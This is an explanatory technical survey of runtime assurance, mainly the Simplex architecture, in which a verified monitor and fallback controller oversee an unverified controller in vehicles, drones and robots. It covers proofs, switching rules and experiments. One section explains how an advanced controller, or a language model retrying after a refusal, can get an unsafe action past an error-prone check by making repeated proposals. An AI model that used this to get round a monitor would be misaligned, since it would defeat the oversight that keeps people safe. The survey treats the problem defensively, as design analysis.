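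Bansal and colleagues' safety layer detects obstacles without classifying them, because a vehicle can avoid an object without knowing what it is. It applies an older geometric algorithm to data from a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams at different angles. The algorithm assumes that the lowest beam hits the ground. It then works upwards, calculating the slope between neighbouring points, and marks an obstacle where the slope changes by more than 10 degrees. From the geometry of the beams, they derive a guarantee that, under stated conditions, the algorithm distinguishes every obstacle from the ground if its height is at least mx + c, where x is its distance and m and c depend on the sensor and its position.

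The safety layer compares its obstacles with those from the neural network. If the network has missed one that the vehicle could hit within its stopping time, the safety layer brakes. For this to work, the vehicle must be able to stop within the distance D at which detection is certain. With braking deceleration a and a total delay L, the highest safe speed is

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

In the simulated car, the braking deceleration a is 7.5 metres per second squared, the delay L is 0.01 seconds and the obstacle is 0.75 metres high, about the height of the back of a saloon car. The safe speed is then 17.71 metres per second (64 km/h), which gives a stopping distance of only about 21 metres, although the LiDAR has a range of 100 metres. The delay is also very short, and if a new scan arrived only every half second, the safe speed would fall to about 14.4 metres per second.

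Fog reduces the guarantee further. In the figures Bansal and colleagues use, haze cuts the LiDAR's range to a tenth, or 10 metres, and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth, or 1 metre. With a 10-metre range, the safe speed is about 12 metres per second. A 1-metre range is shorter than the 3.9 metres at which the lowest beam reaches the ground, so the algorithm's first assumption fails and the roof sensor alone provides no guarantee at any speed.

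Bansal and colleagues tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public driving data. Of the 98,224 labelled obstacles, 7,565 posed a risk of collision and were far enough away for the algorithm to apply. An automatic comparison found that the algorithm had detected 7,402 of these. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that it had detected them too, attributing 153 of the mismatches to inaccurate labels and 10 to the algorithm splitting one vehicle into two. The result supports the geometric analysis, but it depends partly on the researchers' own judgement. The same objects also appear in many successive frames, so the data amount to far fewer than 7,565 independent tests.

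The guarantee covers stationary obstacles and obstacles moving away, but not a car that pulls out in front, an object that absorbs or transmits laser light, or an attacker who feeds the LiDAR false signals. The geometric proof covers only the separation of obstacles from the ground, not the rest of the algorithm, which filters noise and draws the obstacles' outlines.

### Letting the monitor use the advanced controller's perception

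A safety layer that receives only obstacle positions will brake for a car parked in the next lane. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reduces this unnecessary braking by letting the safety layer use the neural network's lane detection. The safety layer then brakes for an undetected obstacle in the car's own lane but only releases the accelerator for one in the next lane.

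This departs from the rule that the decision module must not depend on the AC, so they set out when it is acceptable. They draw the vehicle's software as a graph in which an arrow from one function to another means that a fault can spread that way, and they compare each function with the AC's obstacle detector:

- The safety layer may use a function if no path of arrows connects it with the obstacle detector in either direction. They put lane detection in this group.
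- It may not use a function that feeds the obstacle detector, such as a program that cleans up the sensor data. A single fault there could make both the AC and the safety layer miss the same obstacle.
- They exclude functions that depend on the obstacle detector, because the graph would then contain a loop, which their analysis does not cover.

In simulation, an obstacle was placed in the next lane and the advanced controller was made to fail to detect it. The vehicle completed the route in 1 of 10 runs with the original safety layer and in 7 of 10 with the version that had lane detection. It hit nothing with either version. When the obstacle was in the vehicle's own lane, the vehicle crashed in every run with the advanced controller alone, but both safety layers stopped it in time.

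The proof assumes that lane detection is correct. Bansal and colleagues compare this to assuming that the brakes work, and they argue that a vehicle with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway. They also say that their design adds no new ways to fail. Their own formulas show that it adds risk when both functions fail at once. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault alone causes a failure, f₂ the probability that a missed obstacle does so without a safety layer, and f₃ the probability that the lane fault misleads the safety layer. If both faults are present, the probability of failure is

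- f₁ with the original safety layer,
- f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁) with the version that uses lane detection,
- f₁ + f₂(1 − f₁) with no safety layer.

If f₁ is 0.1, f₂ is 0.9 and f₃ is 0.5, these come to 10, 50.5 and 91 percent. In the extra cases, the vehicle drives towards an obstacle in its own lane because the safety layer wrongly estimates that the obstacle is in the next lane.

How often the two faults occur together depends on what the two functions share. The definition of independence forbids a path between them but allows a common source. In the experiments, lane and obstacle detection both came from a single end-to-end neural network with camera and LiDAR inputs, so glare or an unusual road could impair both at once. Before using lane detection in this way, an engineer would have to verify it or at least measure how often it and obstacle detection fail together.

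### Why repeated proposals can defeat a test

When the AC proposes an unsafe action in *Synergistic Simplex*, the safety layer also reports which constraint the action violates and requests another proposal. In a separate simulation, this let the vehicle finish the route in 29 of 39 runs with an undetected obstacle in its lane. Repeated requests do not compromise safety in this design, because the proof assumes that the check never accepts an unsafe action.

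Many checks do make mistakes, for example those that rely on noisy measurements, random simulations or a learned critic. Wan and colleagues consider a test that wrongly admits each bad proposal 5 percent of the time. Suppose every available action is bad and the AC keeps proposing different ones until the test admits one. If the errors are independent, the probability that it admits at least one of k proposals is

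1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ

This is 40 percent for 10 proposals and 92 percent for 50. The AC can make this many proposals without being malicious, since planning programs routinely generate many candidates and a language model can try again after a refusal.

The probability depends on how the errors are related. If the test makes the same error on every proposal, the probability stays at 5 percent even after 50 attempts. If no two errors occur together, the probability reaches 50 percent at 10 proposals and 100 percent at 20. An engineer who does not know how the errors are related has to allow for the second case.

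### Certifying a whole set of actions

Wan and colleagues address this by having the decision module calculate a set of permitted actions before the AC proposes any. They call an action viable if it keeps the plant safe and leaves the RC able to recover. The decision module executes the AC's proposal if it is in the set, and otherwise the RC takes over. The engineer then has to limit the probability that the set contains any action that is not viable, instead of the error rate for each action separately.

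For the braking vehicle at 92 metres and 5 metres per second, with a check every 0.5 seconds, the viable commands are all accelerations up to about 2.8 metres per second squared. If the position may be wrong by 1 metre, the decision module has to assume 93 metres, and the limit falls to about 1.7. The AC's proposals do not affect either limit.

They prove that this condition on the permitted set is necessary and sufficient for a guarantee that covers every AC. If the set contains only viable actions, no AC can cause a non-viable action to be executed. If it contains a non-viable action, some AC will propose it, because the class of all ACs includes one that has access to the true state, the measurement errors and the permitted set. The worst-case probability of executing a non-viable action therefore equals the probability that the set contains one.

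The condition is necessary only for excluding actions that are not viable. A system can be safe without meeting it, because an action without a guarantee of recovery may still turn out well. A real AC also has less information than the worst-case AC in the proof, so the actual risk may be lower. But an engineer who relies on this is making an assumption about the AC, which has to be justified separately.

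The decision module may still use information from the AC if that information can only shrink the set of permitted actions. Nesti and colleagues, for example, suggest that a monitor could estimate how uncertain the neural network is. Switching to the RC when the network seems uncertain only removes permitted actions, so the guarantee still holds. Skipping a check when the network reports high confidence invalidates the guarantee, because a faulty network can report high confidence all the time.

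### A budget for the remaining risk

To allow for measurement errors, the decision module keeps a set of states that the plant could be in and permits only actions that are viable in all of them. Wan and colleagues show that the probability of violating S during a run of fixed length is then at most

Γ + Σε + η

Here Γ is a probability and has nothing to do with the starting assumptions that the same letter denoted in the proof rule. Each term pays for a different kind of failure:

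| Term | What it covers | Example for the braking vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Γ | At some moment in the run, the true state is outside the set of possible states. | The position is wrong by more than the 1 metre allowed. |
| Σε | At some check, the decision module permits an action that is not viable in all the possible states. The sum adds up this risk over all the checks. | A random search for the worst case fails to find it. |
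| η | The design-time proof about the plant and the RC does not hold. | A disturbance exceeds what the proof allows for. |

The bound holds for every AC, even if somebody replaces the AC during the run.

The middle term, Σε, can grow quickly. A decision module that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks in an hour. If each check has a one-in-a-million chance of error, Σε is 3.6 percent over that hour. If the module instead uses a fixed calculation that is proved correct, such as the formula for the braking vehicle, Σε is zero. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend using statistics only to estimate the state, not in the admission check.

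If each of 13 state variables is estimated with its own 95 percent interval and the errors are independent, all 13 true values lie inside their intervals only 51 percent of the time. The value of Γ must also cover the whole run, not just a single check, and it must hold for any AC. An engineer might measure sensor errors while one AC drives and then install another that drives into low sun more often. The measured error rate may then be too low. A hard limit on the sensor error avoids this problem because it does not depend on which AC is driving.

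The classical Simplex architecture is the special case in which the decision module has the exact state, receives one proposal per check and uses a fixed rule. Γ and Σε are then zero, and only η remains.

The preprint contains no experiments and leaves open how to calculate the viable actions for a particular machine, which is the task of premises 2 and 3. It also assumes that all commands pass through a single decision module. If there were several decision modules on separate channels, the risk calculation would have to be redone.

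### When the sensors cannot tell two states apart

Better calculation cannot make up for missing information. Suppose a vehicle is driving in fog and the road ahead is either clear or blocked. "Continue" is a viable action in the first state but not in the second. Three numbers describe the decision module's situation:

- q is the risk it may take. When the road is blocked, the probability that its permitted set contains a bad action must be no more than q.
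- b is the usefulness it may lose. When the road is clear, it must permit "continue" with a probability of at least 1 − b.
- d measures how well the available observations distinguish the two states. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two states give to any event the decision module could observe. If the observations look the same in both states, d is 0, and if they never overlap, d is 1.

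Wan and colleagues prove that

q + b + d ≥ 1

When the road is blocked, the decision module permits "continue" with a probability of at most q. When the road is clear, this probability must be at least 1 − b. The module's decision depends only on its observations and its own random choices, so the probability can be at most d higher when the road is clear than when it is blocked. Therefore 1 − b ≤ q + d, which proves the inequality.

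If q is 0.01 and b is 0.10, d must be at least 0.89. For a single measurement with normally distributed errors, the average readings in the two states must then be at least about 3.2 standard deviations apart. The best test on such a measurement needs about 3.6 standard deviations to reach both targets, so the inequality rules out some designs but does not guarantee that the others work.

If an obstacle is completely hidden and d is 0, a decision module with a 1 percent risk limit must reject "continue" at least 99 percent of the time on a clear road. More measurements help only if they contain information about whether the obstacle is there.

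Wan and colleagues describe three ways around the problem:

- The designers can exclude one of the states beforehand. On a fenced test track, for example, they may be able to prove that no obstacle can be present.
- The AC can take only actions that are viable in both states. The speed limit in Perception Simplex works this way, because below that speed the vehicle can stop for a stationary obstacle that it has not yet detected.
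- If no such action exists, the decision module can hand over to the RC.

These are the only options when no risk is acceptable. Designers can also accept a limited risk by choosing a larger q.

Handing over helps only if the RC is safe in both states, and the RC must use the same uncertain information. An RC that only brakes needs very little information, but the fixed-wing drone's RC uses the drone's position and heading at handover to calculate how far to turn and fly. If the heading is wrong by 5 degrees, the drone misses the centre of the airspace by about 35 metres after flying 400 metres back. For such an RC, the engineer must also include the measurement errors in the proof of premise 3.

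## Returning control, and several switched pairs in one system

The basic proof rule covers one AC and one RC, and it allows control to return to the AC but doesn't require it. A delivery drone that switched to its RC permanently after one gust would complete few deliveries. One extra premise is enough to cover the return. Most vehicles also have several controllers, and each may have its own fallback. Several pairs are harder to handle, because one fallback can violate an assumption in the proof of another.

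### The switchback rule

Slagel and colleagues add a second condition, N, which the monitor checks while the RC is in charge. The RC may run while N is true. The system becomes

((?M; m(α)) ∪ (?¬M; n(β)))∗

where n(β) is the RC monitored in the same way as the AC, with N in place of M. Premises 1 and 2 stay as they were. Premise 3 becomes G ⊢ [n(β)∗]S, and there is a fourth premise:

¬N ⊢ M

This premise requires M to be true whenever N is false, so the AC may run whenever the RC has to stop. The safety argument from the basic rule works without it. It is there to exclude states in which neither controller may run. In such a state the formula allows no motion, so a proof about it would succeed trivially, while the real vehicle would keep moving with neither controller running.

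The new premise 3 is weaker than the old one because the RC has to keep the plant safe only until one sampling interval after N turns false. The fixed-wing drone's RC, for example, no longer needs a plan for what to do at the centre of the airspace. The weaker premise is enough only if a working AC is available. If the AC has crashed, the RC has to stay in control, and the engineer needs the original premise, which has no time limit.

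Slagel and colleagues prove a separate regain rule. The notation ⟨a⟩P means that at least one run of a ends in a state where P is true. If ¬M ⊢ ⟨n(β)⟩M and ¬N ⊢ M, then from every state where M is false, some run of the whole system makes M true again.

The regain rule requires only that M become true in some run, and it sets no time limit. In the example of the drone that follows a leader, both fly at 10 to 20 metres per second, the required spacing is 10 metres, and the AC may fly while the gap exceeds 45 metres. Suppose the RC takes over at a gap of 41 metres, with the follower flying at 20 metres per second and the leader at 10. The follower slows to 10, and the gap shrinks to 16 metres. If the leader never changes speed, the gap stays there and M never becomes true. The rule's premise still holds, because the leader speeds up in another run.

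### Rapid switching

Suppose the leader flies at a steady 15 metres per second and the AC always chooses 20. The monitor checks once a second. At a gap of 46 metres the AC takes over. A second later the gap is 41, so the RC takes control and slows the follower at 2 metres per second squared. Six seconds later the gap is 46 again and the AC returns. The follower never comes closer than about 35 metres, so it is safe, but it speeds up and slows down every seven seconds for the rest of the flight.

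Hysteresis reduces this by setting a stricter condition for returning control than for keeping it. If N is "the gap is at most 90 metres", the RC keeps control until the gap exceeds 90:

| Control returns when the gap exceeds | AC in charge | RC in charge | AC's share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 m | 1 s | 6 s | 14% |
| 90 m | 10 s | 15 s | 40% |

The fourth premise holds because any gap above 90 is also above 45. The formula does not enforce the wait, because the repetition inside n(β) may stop early. The proof therefore covers a system that returns control at any gap from 45 to 90 metres, so the programmer has to build in the delay.

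Slagel and colleagues call their follow-the-leader example a hysteresis controller, but their draft never defines N for it. In their fixed-wing example, N is the opposite of M, so the AC regains control as soon as the drone re-enters the inner circle and may turn it outwards again. Mehmood and colleagues leave a gap between the two switching conditions. Their decision module returns control only when the safety function h exceeds m times the one-step margin at which it switches to the RC. The AC then keeps control for at least m steps, provided the amount h could fall per step does not grow in the meantime.

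The other common remedy is a minimum dwell time, the shortest time the system must spend under one controller before it may switch. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on a delivery robot, control returns to the AC only when the state predicted from the AC's command lies in the RC's safe region and at least the dwell time has passed since the RC took over. The paper also mentions the average dwell time, which permits an occasional quick switch if the switches are far enough apart on average.

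### Why two stable controllers can be unstable together

Dwell times come from the theory of switched systems, where rapid switching can destabilize a plant that each controller would stabilize alone. Suppose two numbers, x and y, describe how far a plant is from its target. Under the AC, the next x is 2y and the next y is 0. Under the RC, the next x is 0 and the next y is 2x. Either controller alone brings both numbers to zero within two steps. But if they alternate, starting with the AC at x = 0 and y = 1, the deviation doubles at every step to 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. This could happen if the AC missed every second deadline and the RC ran in its place.

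A proved invariant still holds under this alternation. Let S require both numbers to stay between −100 and 100. The RC can recover if x is within 50 of zero and y within 100, so the AC may run only while y is within 25. When y reaches 64, the monitor prevents the AC from running, and one more step of the RC brings both numbers to zero. The system never leaves the recoverable region, because the proof covers every pass of the loop regardless of how often the controllers switch. Performance is still terrible, since alternation turns a deviation of 1 into one of 64.

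Stability is not necessary for every safety property, although Jäger and colleagues call it a necessary condition for safety. A robot can stay within 1 metre of its path, for example, while swinging from side to side forever. Stability matters for safety mainly when the designers use it to prove that the RC's region is invariant.

In *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching*, Chekan, Etesami and Langbort (2026) study how long the dwell time must be. In their setting, an outside agent dictates the sequence of modes, and the algorithm chooses when to switch and how to control the plant in each mode. They call the switching safe if the expected squared size of the state at each switch is at most a fixed fraction of its value at the previous switch, plus an allowance for noise. Unlike S, this condition limits an average and does not forbid any particular state.

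One of their definitions shows where the dwell time comes from. Under a suitable controller, and without noise, the deviation after k steps is at most

κ(1 − γ)ᵏ

times its starting size. The factor κ allows for temporary growth, and γ is the rate of decay. If κ is 3 and γ is 0.1, the system has to stay in the mode for 11 steps before the deviation is certain to be smaller than at the start. This calculation requires a model of the plant. The main contribution of Chekan and colleagues is an algorithm that estimates the dwell time from data when the model is unknown.

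In a Simplex system, only the RC can have a minimum dwell time. If the AC also had to stay in control for 11 steps, the monitor could not remove it at the next check, and premise 2 would fail. The designers cannot prove the whole system stable from the RC's dwell time alone, because an unverified AC may increase the deviation each time it takes control.

### SOTER: return as a condition on every run

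The SOTER framework of Desai and colleagues includes the return to the AC in the design from the start. A programmer declares a module from the two controllers, the "safe" and "safer" sets and a checking period, Δ. The compiler generates the decision module, which follows two rules:

- It switches from the AC to the RC if any controller could take the plant out of the safe set within 2Δ.
- It switches from the RC to the AC if the state is in the safer set.

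It looks two periods ahead because one period may pass before the next check and another before the RC runs.

A module is well-formed if it meets four conditions:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Timing and outputs | Both controllers run at least once every Δ and write to the same outputs. |
| Safety of the RC | From any safe state, the RC keeps the plant in the safe set for ever. |
| Return | From any safe state, the RC brings the plant into the safer set within a finite time and keeps it there for at least Δ. |
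| Any controller | From any safer state, no controller can take the plant out of the safe set within 2Δ. |

The return condition is stronger than the NASA regain rule because it covers every run under the RC. Since the plant must stay in the safer set for at least Δ, one of the periodic checks will occur while it is there. The printed formula refers to all states reached up to a time T, which include the starting state, so it makes sense only if it means the states reached at T. Desai and colleagues point out that their safety theorem does not use this condition, so a module that never returned control would still be safe.

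The any-controller condition guarantees the AC only one period of control before the next switch. Desai and colleagues defined the safer set for their drone's flight module as exactly those states from which no controller can take the drone out of the safe set within 2Δ. The AC therefore regains control at the same threshold at which it loses it, with no hysteresis.

Their battery module has a wide band between switching to the RC and switching back. The RC lands the drone when two more periods of the most wasteful flying might leave too little charge to land, and the AC returns only when the charge exceeds 85 percent. But the module does not meet the safety condition as stated, because its safe set is "the charge is above zero". That set includes a drone high in the air with 1 percent left, which no landing planner can land safely. A suitable safe set would require enough charge to land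 from the present height. The switching rule already maintains this, so the mistake is in the stated set, not the drone's behavior.

### Combining modules, and what the drone trials found

Under SOTER's second theorem, a system of several well-formed modules satisfies all their safety properties at once if no two modules share a controller, a decision module or an output. The modules may share inputs, because each module's proof allows its inputs to take any values.

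Desai and colleagues used this to split "the drone never hits an obstacle" into two properties. The planner's module ensures that the planned path is clear, and the flight module ensures that the drone follows the path closely. With the battery module, the drone had three separately proved pairs.

On one simulated test course, the drone took 10 seconds with the AC alone but sometimes collided. It took 24 seconds with the RC alone and 14 seconds with both. In 104 hours of simulated surveillance over about 1,500 kilometres, the ACs were in control more than 96 percent of the time. The RCs took over and prevented a possible failure 109 times.

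The drone also crashed 34 times. Each time, the decision module switched correctly, but the operating system did not run the RC in time. If the 109 successes exclude these crashes, the fallback failed in about a quarter of the cases where the drone needed it. The crashes do not contradict the theorem, because its timing condition did not hold. Desai and colleagues expected a real-time operating system to prevent such crashes.

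In *ULGEN*, Yalcinkaya, Torfah and colleagues (2023) traced this kind of failure to the order in which SOTER's processes run. SOTER runs the two controllers and the decision module as separate processes, and its theory does not specify which runs first when all are due at once. ULGEN, a successor framework, instead makes the decision and runs the chosen controller as one uninterruptible operation. They tested both frameworks on a simulated robot that had to stop at a given position. With one processing thread, both always stopped it in time. With two threads, the SOTER program failed in 82 of 100 runs and the ULGEN program in none.

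ULGEN also generalises the module in several ways:

- A module can have more than two controllers, for example one for each kind of weather. Each controller has a region of states in which it may be selected and a number of runs before the next decision.
- A module can run when a message arrives, as well as at fixed times. A planner, for instance, needs to run only when there is somewhere to go.
- Messages have priorities, so a request for a route to the charging station overtakes a request for the next waypoint.

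To show that the advanced controller could be arbitrarily bad, Yalcinkaya and colleagues used one that ignored its inputs, turning left 20 percent of the time and driving forward otherwise. A search program varied the starting positions over 100 simulations but never made the robot run out of charge. The compiler does not check the main safety conditions, so the programmer has to prove that the regions and decision intervals are safe.

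Both frameworks keep modules from interfering by restricting what they share. SOTER does not let modules share outputs. ULGEN does not let separate state machines share variables, and within one machine it lets modules share them only if their safety properties are identical. These restrictions have to cover physical quantities as well as program variables, because two programs with no variables in common still interfere if both drain the same battery.

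### Contracts between components

A fallback sometimes depends on another component. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes a rover that visits a list of targets without a map and must not run out of power. Its mission planner chooses the next target, and its navigation component drives there. When the battery runs low, the planner's RC chooses the last power station as the target, but the rover can still run out of power if the navigation component takes a long detour on the way.

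Assume-guarantee contracts address this. A contract lists what a component assumes about the others and what it guarantees in return. The planner guarantees that the rover always has enough energy to get back to the last power station. It assumes that, whenever its RC is in charge, the return trip uses at most (1 + ε) times the energy used on the way out. The navigation component guarantees this bound. Its own RC can meet the bound because it retraces the recorded outward route, which is also free of obstacles.

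With p for the planner's assumption and q for its promise, the proof rule is

⟨p⟩ planner ⟨q⟩ and ⟨true⟩ navigation ⟨p⟩ together imply ⟨true⟩ planner ‖ navigation ⟨q⟩

The left bracket contains what the component assumes at the start of an update period, and the right bracket contains what it guarantees until the end of that period. "True" means that it assumes nothing. (The navigation component does assume some facts about the rover's hardware, and a first use of the same rule disposes of those.)

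The engineer can now work out the planner's switch condition without looking inside the navigation component. The planner has to hand over to its RC when the charge is no more than

E + T + E + (1 + ε)F

where E is the most energy the rover can use in one planning period, T is the cost of turning round, and F is the energy spent since the last power station. E appears twice because the rover might drive on for one more period and then have to come back over the same ground. In the simulation, E was 2.032 units of a 100-unit battery, T was 1.524 and ε was zero.

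The navigation component's AC, which drives towards the target, does not guarantee anything about energy. The two components therefore have to switch together, so the planner's decision module sends a direct signal that forces navigation onto its RC. Phan and colleagues call this coordinated switching. SOTER has no equivalent, and Desai and colleagues left it for future work.

In the simulation, the rover turned back with 29.07 units and reached the station with 0.07. Phan and colleagues present this as evidence that the switch condition is tight. The result also depends heavily on the contract. The outward trip had used about 27.5 units, so a return trip that needed only 1 percent more energy would have left the rover stranded. So would a delay of one navigation period (0.1 seconds) at full power before the coordinated switch. On a real rover, ε has to cover the worst errors in steering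 and position.

The contracts also avoid a calculation that grows exponentially with the number of switched pairs. A single decision module for n pairs would have to choose among 2ⁿ combinations of ACs and RCs (1,024 for ten pairs), and its designers would have to compute a recoverable region for each combination.

### Assumptions that run in a circle

In the rover's proof, the planner depends on navigation but not the other way round. In other systems, two components often depend on each other. Suppose two robots, A and B, carry a tray, and each can keep its end level only if the other does. The claims "A's end is level if B's end is level" and "B's end is level if A's end is level" don't prove that either end is level, because both claims are also true when both ends have dropped.

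The argument becomes sound if each component relies only on what the other did one step earlier. Let p(k) mean that A keeps its promise at step k, and q(k) that B does. The engineer proves

- p(0) and q(0),
- if p(k) and q(k), then p(k + 1),
- if p(k) and q(k), then q(k + 1).

By induction, both promises hold at every step. If either were ever broken, there would be a first step where it broke. Both promises would have held at the step before, so the proofs rule out that first failure.

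Phan and colleagues build such a delay into their model. When two components feed each other, the one that runs first receives the other's output from the previous tick of a common clock. Their proofs use only the one-directional rule, but they note that circular rules of this kind fit their framework.

The rover's clock ticks every 0.05 seconds and its top speed is 0.8 metres per second, so the delay may leave its recorded position off by up to 4 centimetres. The safety margins have to include that distance. Each promise also has to cover the motion between ticks, or the induction will prove only that the tray is level at each tick.

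### When every robot has its own fallback

Mehmood and colleagues apply Simplex to groups of robots with no central controller. Each robot has its own AC, RC and decision module, and it knows the states of its neighbours but not their next commands. "Robots i and j must not collide" then restricts a pair of commands that two separate computers choose. For commands uᵢ and uⱼ, the restriction has the form

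Puᵢ + Quⱼ ≤ b

They divide it equally, so that robot i has to ensure Puᵢ ≤ b/2 and robot j has to ensure Quⱼ ≤ b/2. If both do so, the original restriction holds. (One definition in the paper gives each robot the whole of b, which would prove nothing, but the formula for the experiments has the correct half.)

The proof for robot i's RC therefore holds only if robot j correctly runs the same scheme. If j is also under its RC, it must accept its half. If j is under its AC, j's decision module must have checked that no command could make the pair unrecoverable before the next step.

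Their flocking experiment illustrates why this assumption matters. The robots can move at up to 2.5 metres per second and brake at up to 5 metres per second squared, and they must stay at least 2 metres apart. Two robots heading straight for each other at top speed can stop in time if both start braking when they are 3.25 metres apart. If one keeps going, the spacing falls below 2 metres in about 0.3 seconds, even if the other brakes as hard as it can.

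With 15 simulated robots, the scheme prevented all violations of the 2-metre spacing, while the flocking algorithm alone caused several. The RCs were in control only 2.47 percent of the time on average.

The safety theorem has a gap when a robot has several neighbours. The robot's RC must find a command that satisfies its half of every restriction at once, and the proof does not show that such a command exists. For example, three of these robots could be in a narrow corridor, with the middle one standing still and the others approaching it from both sides at 2.5 metres per second. According to the formula for pairs, each outer robot can be as close as 2.31 metres, because the middle robot will help by accelerating away from it. But the middle robot cannot accelerate away from both. If it stays put, each outer robot needs 0.625 metres to stop and ends up 1.69 metres away, so the group is not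 recoverable even though every pair is.

### One fallback climbs and the other descends

The same problem can arise inside a single aircraft. Suppose an aircraft will cross a ridge in 20 seconds and must then be at least 300 metres high. Another aircraft will cross the same point at the same moment at 400 metres, and the two must be at least 150 metres apart vertically. To keep that separation, the first aircraft must be at 250 metres or lower, or at 550 or higher. It can climb or descend at up to 10 metres per second, so it can change its height by at most 200 metres, and it has no room to turn.

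One RC protects against terrain by climbing to 300 metres if the aircraft is lower. Another protects against traffic by descending to 250 metres if it is higher. Each is easy to prove safe for its own property:

| Height now | Terrain RC alone | Traffic RC alone | Can any manoeuvre satisfy both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 100 m | fails | works | No |
| 100 m to just under 350 m | works | works | No |
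| 350 to 450 m | works | works | Yes, by climbing at full rate for all 20 seconds |
| Above 450 m | works | fails | Yes, by the same climb or by staying high enough |

At 270 metres, both proofs apply, but the aircraft still cannot avoid both the ground and the traffic. It cannot be above 300 metres and below 250 metres at once, and it cannot reach 550 metres in time. The states from which the aircraft can satisfy both properties are only part of the intersection of the two recoverable regions, because having one manoeuvre that avoids the ground and another that avoids the traffic does not guarantee that a single manoeuvre avoids both.

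Between 350 and 450 metres, a full-rate climb would save the aircraft, but neither RC performs this manoeuvre, and it is not in either proof. At 400 metres, the terrain RC has no reason to act, and the aircraft flies level into the traffic. The traffic RC descends to 250 metres, which is too low for the ridge.

SOTER's theorem does not apply here because both RCs command the same elevator. ULGEN also excludes the design, because the two modules have different safety properties for the same variable. These rules prevent a false proof of safety, but they do not make the aircraft safe.

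A common practical answer is to rank the dangers. On airliners, the traffic system TCAS II stops commanding descents when the aircraft is close to the ground, and ground-proximity warnings take precedence over traffic alerts. In the example, an aircraft at 270 metres would climb to 300 and pass 100 metres below the other aircraft, which violates the required separation but is much better than hitting the ridge. Ranking determines which property the system gives up, but does not prove that both hold.

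To prove both, the engineer has to treat "clear of terrain and clear of traffic" as a single safety property, with one RC and one carry-over condition. The switch condition then has to trigger before the two demands conflict. An aircraft flying level at 270 metres needs 28 seconds to climb to 550 metres, so the monitor has to take control from the AC at least 28 seconds before the aircraft reaches the ridge, plus the usual allowance for the sampling interval. For the terrain alone, 3 seconds would be enough.

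## Replacing the proof of the fallback with checks during operation

Premise 3 of the NASA rule covers every state in G, but a machine is in only one state at a time, and to be safe it needs just one recovery that works from that state. If a computer can find and check such a recovery before each of the AC's commands takes effect, engineers don't have to prove in advance that the RC works from every other state in G.

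### Two schools of thought

Hobbs and colleagues describe two schools of thought about the fallback, and they note that both can provide formal guarantees.

The first school puts most of the verification work into the RC, the monitor and the switching logic. It favours simple rules and preplanned manoeuvres because engineers can examine them thoroughly before the machine enters service. The onboard computer then has little to calculate, and people can learn what the machine will do. Pilots liked Auto GCAS partly because its manoeuvre matched their own training. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* still builds its runtime layer around a verified safe controller. The disadvantage, as Jäger and colleagues point out, is that the RC's certified region limits how freely the AC can run.

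The second school assumes nothing about the RC. It can be an online optimiser or a neural network, which may work well in practice but be very hard to verify. A trusted monitor checks each recovery the RC computes by simulating it. If a recovery fails the check, the machine can follow the last one that passed.

Many designs verify part of the fallback in advance and check the rest during operation. Auto GCAS predicts its recovery path during flight, but it uses a fixed manoeuvre that engineers verified beforehand. Hobbs and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which the computer can simulate a shorter recovery if engineers prove a larger region safe in advance.

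### One cycle of Black-Box Simplex

Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues (2025), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, apply the second approach to the Simplex architecture ("CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems). The decision module uses no information about the inner workings of either controller. It always stores one sequence of commands, and each control cycle has five steps:

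1. The AC proposes a single command for the current state.
2. The RC takes this command as the first in a new sequence. It adds commands of its own, starting from the state that would follow.
3. The decision module simulates the whole sequence. If disturbances can affect the plant, it computes all the states that the plant could reach.
4. If S stays true throughout, and repeating the last command would keep it true forever, the new sequence replaces the stored one. Otherwise, the decision module keeps the old sequence.
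5. The decision module sends the first stored command to the actuators and removes it from the sequence. If only one command is left, it keeps that command and repeats it.

In the braking vehicle example, the limit is again at 100 metres, acceleration and braking are at most 4 metres per second squared, and each cycle lasts half a second. When the vehicle is at 90 metres and moving at 5 metres per second, the AC proposes full acceleration, and the RC adds "brake fully, then hold the brakes". In the simulation, the vehicle reaches 93 metres at 7 metres per second after one cycle, then brakes to a stop at 99.1 metres. The decision module accepts the sequence because the vehicle stops before the limit.

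Half a second later, the AC proposes full acceleration again. The simulated vehicle now stops at 107.1 metres. The decision module rejects the new sequence and sends the stored command to brake, so the real vehicle still stops at 99.1 metres. If the RC then develops a fault and proposes releasing the brakes, the decision module rejects that too, and the vehicle keeps braking.

If either controller gets stuck or the simulation takes too long, the stored sequence continues.

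### Why the stored sequence is enough

Sheikhi and colleagues call a sequence permanently safe from a given state if S stays true while the plant executes the commands and then repeats the last one forever, whatever the permitted disturbances do. Their proof uses this invariant:

*The stored sequence is permanently safe from the current state.*

The engineer makes this true at the start by supplying a first sequence. For a parked car, "hold the brakes" is enough.

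Now suppose the invariant holds at the beginning of a cycle. The decision module either keeps the stored sequence or replaces it with another that it has shown to be permanently safe from the same state, so the invariant still holds. The plant then executes the first command. The remaining commands are permanently safe from the new state, because they are the rest of a run in which S stays true forever. If there was only one command, the decision module repeats it, which the definition of permanently safe also covers. By induction, the invariant holds in every cycle, and so does S. The proof makes no assumptions about the output of either controller.

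A decision module that rejected every proposal would also satisfy this proof, but the AC would never control the machine. Sheikhi and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which they call transparency. The AC's command always reaches the plant if

- every command from the AC leaves the plant in a state from which some permanently safe sequence exists,
- the RC finds a permanently safe sequence beginning with the AC's command whenever there is one, and
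- the decision module accepts every permanently safe sequence.

Real optimisers and simulators rarely meet the last two conditions exactly, so only experiments can show how much control the AC keeps in practice.

### What happens to the three premises

Black-Box Simplex fits the NASA rule if the stored sequence counts as part of the system's state. The RC in the rule, β, is then a program that plays back the stored commands, and G is the condition that the stored sequence is permanently safe. Premise 3 follows from the definition of G. Establishing premise 2 now takes most of the work, because the decision module has to make G true again each time it accepts a command from the AC.

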